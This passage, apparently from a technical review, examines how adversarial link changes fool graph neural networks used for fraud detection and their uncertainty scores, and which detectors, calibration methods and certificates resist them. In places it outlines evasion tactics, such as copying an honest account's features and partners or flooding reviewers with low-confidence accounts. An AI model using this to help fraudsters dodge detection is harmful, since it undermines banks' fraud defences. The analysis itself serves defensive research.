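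The walks make each neighbour's values more reliable by including its surroundings. On Citeseer, they raised the AUROC for detecting Nettack's targets from 0.825 to 0.881.

As false links are added, this variance falls more slowly than the disagreement between dropout passes. If neighbours belong to two opposite groups and a share $f$ of them are false, the variance is proportional to $f(1-f)$. For the account with three true links, this product is 0.245 with four false links and 0.16 with twelve, a drop of about a third, while the majority vote becomes almost unanimous. But the honest shop with three honest and four fraudulent partners has the same 0.245 as the attacked account with four false links.

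Xu and colleagues tested DetectA on four citation graphs. For each targeted attack, they chose 40 nodes and allowed as many changes as the node had links. For attacks on the whole graph, they allowed changes to 5% of the edges and counted every node with a changed neighbourhood as attacked. The table averages the AUROCs over the four graphs. Amen is a general anomaly detector that compares features with links. Jaccard measures how similar a node's features are to its neighbours'. DTA is a statistical test of disagreement among neighbours from *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (2021). IG-JSMA is another gradient-based attack.

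| Attack | Amen | Jaccard | DTA | DetectA, variance | DetectA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FGA | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DICE | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Metattack | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Attacks that add conflicting neighbours are clearly detectable. DICE is harder to detect, probably in part because it also deletes links. When a fraudulent account loses a link to another fraudulent account, its remaining neighbours may all agree. The indirect version of Nettack changes links at least two steps away from its target and leaves the target's own neighbours in place, and no method in the table averages more than 0.67 against it.

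A node counts as attacked in these AUROCs whether or not its label changed, so they are not directly comparable with the AUROCs for wrong predictions on clean graphs.

### How much does counting links explain?

The similarity version of DetectA has the best results for direct targeted attacks, but by its printed formula it hardly measures conflict at all. It fills a matrix with the similarities between an account's neighbours,

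$$W_{ij}=\exp\bigl(-0.01\,\|R_i-R_j\|^2\bigr)$$

where $R_i$ contains the values for neighbour $i$ from the random walks, and takes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix as the score. With the stated settings, each $R_i$ is a sum of probability vectors with a total weight of about 2.95. The squared distance between two of them can't exceed about 17.4, so every entry of the matrix lies between 0.84 and 1.

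For an account with $d$ neighbours, the largest eigenvalue then lies between $0.84d$ and $d$. The score is almost a count of the account's links, lowered slightly by conflict among neighbours. An account with four neighbours scores at most 4. If an attacker links it to any four more accounts, it scores at least 6.7.

The high AUROCs for Nettack and FGA may therefore come largely from the added links. Xu and colleagues observe that this version works best on nodes with many neighbours, which fits this explanation, but they didn't use a simple link count as a baseline. The variance version is better evidence that conflict is detectable, and its averages of 0.90 for both attacks are still good.

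Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, provide more evidence that the structure of a node's neighbourhood can reveal an attack. They ignore node features and describe each node with 17 structural attributes, including its number of links, its position on shortest paths through the graph, and the density of the surrounding subgraph. They then train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to separate attacked nodes from clean ones. The number of links was among the four most informative attributes for detecting Nettack on all three citation graphs.

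With all 17 attributes, the AUROC for Nettack was 0.819 on Citeseer, 0.825 on Cora and PubMed, and 0.914 on Polblogs, a denser network of blogs. For Metattack, it ranged from 0.919 to 0.971 on the three graphs that could be tested. The four best attributes alone did nearly as well.

The highest figures, between 0.973 and 0.985, were for GradArgmax, an attack that could delete up to two links. They are less impressive than they look because most of the attacked nodes on the citation graphs had no links left. The detector therefore mainly had to find isolated nodes, which doesn't require machine learning.

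Unlike DetectA, this detector needs examples of attacks for training. Zhu and colleagues kept only the attacks that had changed the label. The remaining attacked nodes are more relevant to the bank because their labels are wrong, but they are probably also easier to detect. The results don't show how well the detector would find a new kind of attack that leaves a different structural pattern.

### When attacks are rare

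In the earlier example with 500 errors among 10,000 accounts, a detector caught 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and about 30% of its flags were correct. With 100 attacked accounts among 10,000, the same detector would flag 80 attacked accounts and 990 clean ones, so only 7.5% of its flags would be correct.

If the scores of attacked and clean accounts follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, which matches the highest average in the DetectA table. The bank would still need to reduce the false-alarm rate to 1%, while catching 80% of the attacks, for almost half of its flags to be correct.

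Wrong labels caused by the attack are even rarer. If the attacker changed one link per account, perhaps 30 of the 100 labels would flip, in line with the one-edge Nettack result on Cora. A detector that catches flipped and unflipped accounts equally well would then have 24 flipped labels among its 1,070 flags.

The proportion of attacked nodes in a test can hide this problem. Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 0.816 for Nettack on Citeseer, so about 82% of the flags were correct. Together with their accuracy and AUROC, this suggests that about half of the test nodes were attacked, and that the detector flagged about 82% of those and 18% of the clean ones. At those rates, if only 1% of nodes were attacked, about 4% of the flags would be correct.

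### Setting a false-alarm rate in advance

Conformal prediction offers a way to control false alarms without knowing what attacks will look like. It compares a new case with a set of clean cases kept out of training. Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, apply it to whole graphs, such as molecules and proteins, in four steps:

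1. Create artificial attacks by adding random noise to clean training graphs.
2. Train a GNN to distinguish the attacked graphs from the clean ones. Its output is the suspicion score.
3. Compute the score for $q$ clean calibration graphs that the detector has not seen.
4. For a new graph, calculate the share of calibration graphs that look more suspicious, and flag the new graph if this share is below a chosen level $\epsilon$.

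Ignoring ties, the share is

$$p=\frac{\text{number of calibration graphs with a higher score}}{q+1}$$

With 999 calibration graphs, a new graph that looks more suspicious than all but 20 of them has $p\approx0.02$, so the method flags it at $\epsilon=0.05$. If new clean graphs come from the same distribution as the calibration graphs, the method falsely flags about 5% of them on average, regardless of how good the score is. With a poor score, it catches fewer attacks.

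The false-alarm rates were close to the targets. At a target of 5%, they ranged from 2.7% to 6.3% across four datasets and two noise levels. At 10%, they ranged from 6.3% to 11.3%. The detector classified 82.9% to 96.1% of graphs correctly on balanced test sets, depending on the dataset, the noise level and the GNN under attack.

The attacks were much easier to detect than those a bank would face. They were random noise of the kind used to train the detector, and were not optimized to fool the classifier. The detection figures are therefore little guide to performance against Nettack or purchased links. The control of false alarms applies more generally, but it requires the clean cases to be comparable. A bank may not meet this condition, because accounts in one payment network share partners, and customers from a new country may differ from all the calibration accounts. Ennadir and colleagues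 leave node classification as an open problem for this reason.

*CRC-SGAD* (2025) detects anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, rather than nodes whose links someone has altered. It aims to bound both false alarms and missed anomalies. It uses two thresholds and returns a set of possible labels for each node instead of always choosing one. It also aims to address the vulnerability of confidence scores to changed links.

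### An energy score for new attackers

The closest recent test of an energy score against attackers is *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, October 2026). Bayram and Cordy train a separate energy-based model on accounts presumed honest, without labelled fraud, rather than scoring a GNN's predictions. They use the model to test whether a new account's features fit its context, which they define as the average features of its partners.

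The score, called Context Boost, is the amount by which the context lowers the model's energy. For hidden units $j$,

$$\text{CB}=\sum_j\bigl[\text{softplus}(a_j+c_j)-\text{softplus}(a_j)\bigr]$$

where $a_j$ comes from the account's own features and $c_j$ from its context. Take one hidden unit with $a_j=1$. If the context supports the features and $c_j=2$, the unit adds 1.74 to the score. With no context it adds nothing, and with $c_j=-2$ it subtracts 1. Low scores are suspicious, and the model flags accounts below a threshold that 95% of held-out honest accounts exceed.

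Bayram and Cordy tested the method on an Ethereum network with about 153,000 nodes and a Reddit network with about 11,000. They inserted four kinds of attacker:

| Attack | Features | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | Fraudulent | Random noise |
| Feature camouflage | Honest-looking | Random noise |
| Sybil attack | Fraudulent | Includes 50 decoy accounts that look nearly honest |
| Relation camouflage | Fraudulent | Includes the 10 honest accounts with the most links |

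The AUROC was at least 0.96 for all four attacks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% while the data drifted over 20 steps, compared with 89% to 100% for a similar model that ignored the context. This is a strong result for a detector that uses no labels, and these networks resemble the bank's more closely than citation graphs do. A 5% rate would still produce about 500 false alarms among 10,000 honest accounts.

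For isolated injection and feature camouflage, the context is Gaussian noise rather than an average over real partners, so these tests are more like the corrupted-feature experiments than like purchased links. The other two attacks use more realistic contexts but leave the account's features fraudulent. None of the four combines honest-looking features with a context that fits them.

A fraudster could try that by copying an honest customer's features and linking to the same partners. The score depends only on an account's features and context, so the copy would get the same score as the original. If the fraudster picked customers at random, about 95% of the copies would pass the threshold.

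## What happens when the attacker targets the confidence score

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wanted a wrong label, and any change in the uncertainty score was a side effect. If a bank reviews its least confident predictions, fraudsters have a reason to attack the score itself. They can do this without changing any predicted labels, so the network's accuracy stays the same and the bank's usual checks don't detect the attack.

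Suppose the bank reviews every account with a confidence below 90%. A fraudulent account that the network labels "honest" with 65% confidence would go to an investigator, but its owner would avoid the review by raising the confidence to 97%.

An attacker can also lower the confidence of correct predictions to overload the reviewers. In the earlier example, the bank flagged 1,350 of 10,000 accounts, and 400 of the flagged accounts had wrong labels. If an attacker pushes another 500 correctly labelled accounts below the threshold, the bank flags 1,850 accounts. If the reviewers can still check only 1,350 of them, picked at random, they will find about 292 errors instead of 400.

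### A confidence attack on GNNs

In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the first attacks of this kind on GNNs. They adapted two attacks from *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024), which distorted the confidence of image classifiers without changing their predicted labels. The attacker knows everything about the model, a GCN, but can change only the target node's own links. The underconfidence attack pushes the node's class probabilities towards an even split, and the overconfidence attack pushes its confidence towards 100%.

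They compared several ways to lower confidence:

| Method | Successful attacks out of 100 | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random link changes | 100 | 0.237 |
| FGA, adapted to target confidence | 76 | 0.285 |
| Full attack | 100 | 0.364 |

A fall of 0.364 would take an account from 97% confidence to about 61%, far below the bank's threshold. But random changes produced a fall about two thirds as large, so most of the damage required no knowledge of the network. On a sparse graph, a random change nearly always adds a link to an unrelated node, which in a payment network would be like a small payment from a stranger.

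Dang and colleagues then measured the ECE of nine calibration methods on up to eight graphs. The table shows three of the methods on three graphs. The values for unaltered graphs come from the overconfidence experiment, so comparing them with the underconfidence results assumes that both experiments used similar networks.

| Graph and method | Unaltered | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
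|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| Cora, CaGCN | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.053 |
| Cora, DCGC | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| Citeseer, temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| Citeseer, CaGCN | 0.034 | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| Citeseer, DCGC | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| PubMed, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| PubMed, CaGCN | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.088 |
| PubMed, DCGC | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

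DCGC is a data-centric method that adjusts link weights to favour informative links. On every graph, it had the lowest ECE of all nine methods after the underconfidence attack. When the attacker's budget grew from half to twice the average number of links per node, DCGC's ECE levelled off, while temperature scaling degraded the most. More calibration data didn't help temperature scaling much.

Dang and colleagues recommend DCGC for this reason, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On Cora, its ECE was lower after the underconfidence attack than on the unaltered graph. If the network was overconfident to begin with, an attack that lowers confidence can improve average calibration while still distorting the confidence of individual nodes. The attack also takes its gradients from the GCN. If those gradients leave out DCGC's changes to the link weights, an attack that accounts for those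 changes might be more effective. The strength of the attack matters too. On PubMed, a basic version raised the ECE of temperature scaling only to 0.074, compared with 0.135 for the full version.

These ECEs are surprisingly small for such a large fall in confidence. If every test node lost 0.364, a well-calibrated network would end up with an ordinary ECE of about 0.36, but the highest value for any method was 0.162. One possible explanation is that the experiments used class-wise ECE, as the paper's theory does. Class-wise ECE measures the calibration error of each class's probabilities separately and averages over the classes. When one class loses 0.364, the others gain 0.364 in total, so the average change per class is $0.728/K$ for $K$ classes:

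| Graph | Classes | $0.728/K$ | Temperature scaling after the underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Cora | 7 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 40 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The match is rough, and the attack may also have been weaker on some graphs. But if the explanation is right, the tiny ECE on OGBN-Arxiv comes mostly from averaging over 40 classes and doesn't show that the network resisted the attack.

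The nine methods don't include MC dropout. The experiments don't include an AUROC for detecting errors, so they don't show how many wrong predictions a review of low-confidence nodes would miss after an attack.

### Are more accurate networks more vulnerable?

Dang and colleagues also present a theorem about the worst case. They assume that the overconfidence attack gives every predicted class a probability of 1, and that the underconfidence attack lowers it to $1/K$ without changing the label. For a network with accuracy $\text{acc}$, they derive

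$$\text{ECE}_{\text{over}}=\frac{(K-2)\,\text{acc}+1}{K},\qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{under}}=\text{acc}-\frac1K$$

Both formulas increase with accuracy when there are more than two classes, so they conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable.

The overconfidence formula is wrong. For seven classes and 80% accuracy, it gives an ECE of 0.71. But when every prediction has 100% confidence, the ordinary ECE is $1-\text{acc}$, which is 0.2 here. The formula also gives 0.86 for a network that is always right with 100% confidence, although such a network is perfectly calibrated.

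The mistake is in the proof, which uses class-wise ECE. Suppose a graph has 700 nodes, 100 in each of seven classes. The network assigns 100 nodes to each class and gets 80 of them right. After the attack, the 100 nodes assigned to the first class have a probability of 1 for that class, and the other 600 have a probability of 0. Two groups of nodes have the wrong probability:

- 20 of the 100 nodes assigned to the first class belong to another class.
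- 20 of the other 600 nodes really belong to the first class.

The calibration error for this class is therefore $(20+20)/700\approx0.057$. The proof replaces the second group with the 480 nodes that the network correctly assigned to other classes, which gives $(20+480)/700\approx0.71$. But those 480 nodes don't belong to the first class, so a probability of 0 is right for them.

With the correct count, each wrong prediction contributes twice, once to the class the network chose and once to the true class. The class-wise ECE is then

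$$\frac{2(1-\text{acc})}{K}$$

The conclusion reverses for overconfidence attacks, because a more accurate network has less room to become overconfident by either definition of ECE. More classes don't make the attack worse either, since the ordinary ECE stays the same and the class-wise ECE falls.

The underconfidence formula is correct for ordinary ECE. In the worst case with seven classes and 80% accuracy, all confidences fall to about 14% while accuracy stays at 80%, so the ECE is about 0.66. The worst case gets worse with higher accuracy and more classes, mainly because an accurate, well-calibrated network starts with higher confidence. Changing a few links may not bring the ECE close to this value. The formula doesn't hold for the class-wise definition in the proof. With $K$ equally common classes, a predicted probability of $1/K$ for each class matches its frequency, so the class-wise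 ECE is zero.

A low ECE after an overconfidence attack shouldn't reassure the bank. If a network with 95% accuracy becomes completely overconfident, its ECE is only 0.05. But all 500 errors among 10,000 accounts have 100% confidence, so no confidence threshold will catch them.

### Earlier attacks on image models

Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting images altered to cause a wrong label. One measured how much the predictions varied over 30 dropout passes. Against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of altered handwritten digits and 95% of altered photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images.

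Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack was designed with knowledge of the dropout detector, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then designed the changes to work under many dropout masks at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. The changes had to be about 1.8 times as large for digits and five times as large for photos, although the changes to the photos were still invisible. They considered dropout the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken.

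Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, studied models that output evidence counts, including Posterior Network, a relative of GPN that doesn't use a graph. Their first attacks aimed only to change the predicted label. They then tried to separate attacked images from clean ones by uncertainty, and measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve. On CIFAR-10, no model scored above 67%, and two fell to about 31% under the largest changes to the images. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, chance is 50% and 31% is close to the lowest possible score, so for those two models nearly all attacked images must have looked more certain than the clean ones.

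Attacks on the uncertainty estimates also stopped the models from recognising unfamiliar images. Posterior Network's score for separating photos of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images fell from 82% to 23% after moderate changes to the house numbers. Training on attacked examples made the models more reliable on either familiar or unfamiliar images, but not on both. One encouraging exception for a bank, whose data come in tables, was that Posterior Network detected very large label attacks on a table of sensor readings with a score of 99%, although it did worse than chance on most smaller ones.

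The closest test of MC dropout against the bank's problem comes from Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack keeps every label but raises the confidence of wrong predictions and lowers that of correct ones. They measured the error rate among the accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. The results below are for the image network MobileNetV2, ranked by the predictive entropy of 30 dropout passes:

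| Attacker's access | Average error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|
| No attack | 9.5% |
| Can only see predicted labels | 27.5% |
| Full access to the network | 62.3% |

The network's overall error rate was about 28% throughout, the same rate that random flagging would give. The attacker with limited access therefore made the dropout score almost useless. The attacker with full access made it much worse than random flagging, because the network's confidence was higher on its errors than on its correct predictions.

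Using the variance between passes instead of entropy gave nearly the same result, 62.4% with ten passes. For all but the smallest changes, attacking the confidence of a single ordinary pass did more damage than attacking the dropout score directly, so an attacker doesn't need to know that the bank uses dropout.

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong. A fraudster knows which predictions about their own accounts are wrong, but would need a good guess for everyone else's.

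None of these three works tested graphs. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a link in a graph is either present or absent, so the exact figures may not carry over. They are still a good reason not to trust an uncertainty score on a graph until someone has attacked it directly.

### Graph defences under adaptive attacks

The best evidence about adaptive attacks on graphs concerns accuracy rather than confidence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reviewed 49 defences, chose seven before running any experiments, and designed a separate attack for each. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, these adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with standard attacks. Almost half the defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others made little difference.

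The first working attack took about half an hour against a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes, and three days against one that simplifies the overall pattern of links. The researchers tuned each defence to resist their attacks, so poor settings don't explain the results.

Robust GCN was one of the seven, but UAG, which uses MC dropout, was only among the 49. *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* reports only a small average loss of accuracy under random noise and adaptive attacks, but this doesn't show whether the model's uncertainty scores still identify the remaining errors.

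The results also matter for detectors of attacked nodes. Many of the defences rely on a property that separates false links from genuine ones, and that property is often based on a single attack such as Nettack. An attacker who knows the property can choose false links that don't have it. DetectA looks for conflict among a node's neighbours, so its AUROC of about 0.9 against Nettack may be lower against an attacker who avoids creating conflict.

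### Limited access and random passes

A real fraudster usually can't see the bank's network or its gradients. This would make the most precise attacks harder but offers little protection against flooding, because random links lowered confidence so much. Attackers can also develop an attack on their own network and then use it against the bank's. In the tests of graph defences, the attack designed for a specific defence was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases, but attacks designed for other defences were often strong too.

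Limits on the attacker's budget are more promising. The largest budget on Cora allows about eight changes per node, which is enough to replace most neighbourhoods. Eight changes would matter much less to an account with 200 partners. The attacker in the experiments can also remove links, while a fraudster can send new payments but can't delete old ones from the bank's records.

Random passes may make an account harder to hide. In the earlier calculation for an account with three true links, adding four false links changed the label but the passes still disagreed, while adding twelve made almost all of them agree. Hiding the account would therefore take about three times as many purchased links as changing its label, and the extra links might look suspicious.

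Random dropout passes don't offer the same protection against flooding, because the attacker wants the passes to disagree. Adding a few conflicting links to each honest account may be enough to make them disagree. Carlini and Wagner's dropout results don't apply here because they concern an attacker who has to keep uncertainty low.

The closest evidence on graphs is for GRAND, one of the seven defences, which trains on many copies of the data with random features removed. It kept some of its advantage over a plain GCN under adaptive attacks, especially on Citeseer. But that advantage was in accuracy, and GRAND uses randomness to improve training, not to measure uncertainty. A more direct test would be to attack a GNN's confidence with dropout on and with it off, changing the same number of links in both cases.

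### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget, including one researchers haven't thought of, can change the predicted label. But a confidence attack is designed to leave the label alone, so protecting against it also requires limits on how far the confidence can move.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, developed the first robustness certificates for GCNs. They consider an attacker who can change a limited number of features of the target node and its neighbours, but not links. For each rival class $y$, they compute a lower bound $m_y$ on the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of $y$. If all the bounds are positive, no such attack can change the predicted label.

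They used the bounds only to certify labels, but the same numbers also limit the confidence:

$$\text{confidence}\ge\frac{1}{1+\sum_{y}e^{-m_y}}$$

where the sum runs over the rival classes. With two classes and a guaranteed gap of at least 1.5, the confidence can't fall below 82%. Swapping the two classes in the calculation gives an upper bound on the gap. If the gap can't exceed 4, the confidence can't rise above 98%. The bank could use the lower limit against flooding and the upper limit against hiding.

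In experiments on several graphs, Zügner and Günnemann could certify only a few nodes of normally trained networks as robust. A special training method increased that number, in some cases fourfold.

*Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, 2026) tracks how uncertainty from noisy or imprecisely measured features passes through the network, and derives certificates that hold with a certain probability. These certificates cover feature changes of limited total size, which could include small errors in a customer's recorded income, but they don't cover purchased links.

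Other methods allow for uncertain links. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) computes a region that contains every possible output of a GCN when some links may or may not exist. In principle, such a region gives both an upper and a lower bound on confidence.

Randomised smoothing is closer to MC dropout. It runs the network on many randomly changed versions of the graph and predicts the most common label. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) uses it to defend against attacks that change links. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) randomly deletes links and hides node features, so messages from an attacked node often don't arrive. If a partner's message reaches an account in at most 25% of passes, changing that partner's features can move the average probability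 by at most 25 percentage points.

Similar reasoning gives a limit for purchased links under edge dropout. If a pass drops all the purchased links, its result is the same as without the attack. With a drop rate of $r$ and $k$ purchased links, the average probability can therefore change by at most $1-r^k$:

| Purchased links | Largest possible change, half of links dropped | Largest possible change, 80% of links dropped |
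|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 88 points | 49 points |
| 12 | almost 100 points | 93 points |

The guarantee is useful against one purchased link but almost useless against twelve. A higher drop rate strengthens the guarantee but also removes genuine evidence. At a drop rate of 80%, an account with three honest partners loses all of them in about half of the passes.

To assess the risk of flooding, the bank would want to know how many accounts an attacker can affect at once. Checking each account separately overestimates this number, because it lets the attacker use the whole budget on every account. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) gives a minimum number of predictions that keep their labels under any single altered graph within the budget. A similar certificate for confidence scores could bound how many accounts an attacker can push below the review threshold.

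Certificates can also apply to wrong predictions. When Kopetzki and colleagues certified the uncertainty scores of image models, Posterior Network wrongly marked 75% of familiar images as unfamiliar in one setting, and the certificate guaranteed that small changes would not correct these errors. Similarly, if a fraudster buys links before a bank computes its certificates, those certificates could guarantee that the fraudster's account keeps its false label and high confidence.
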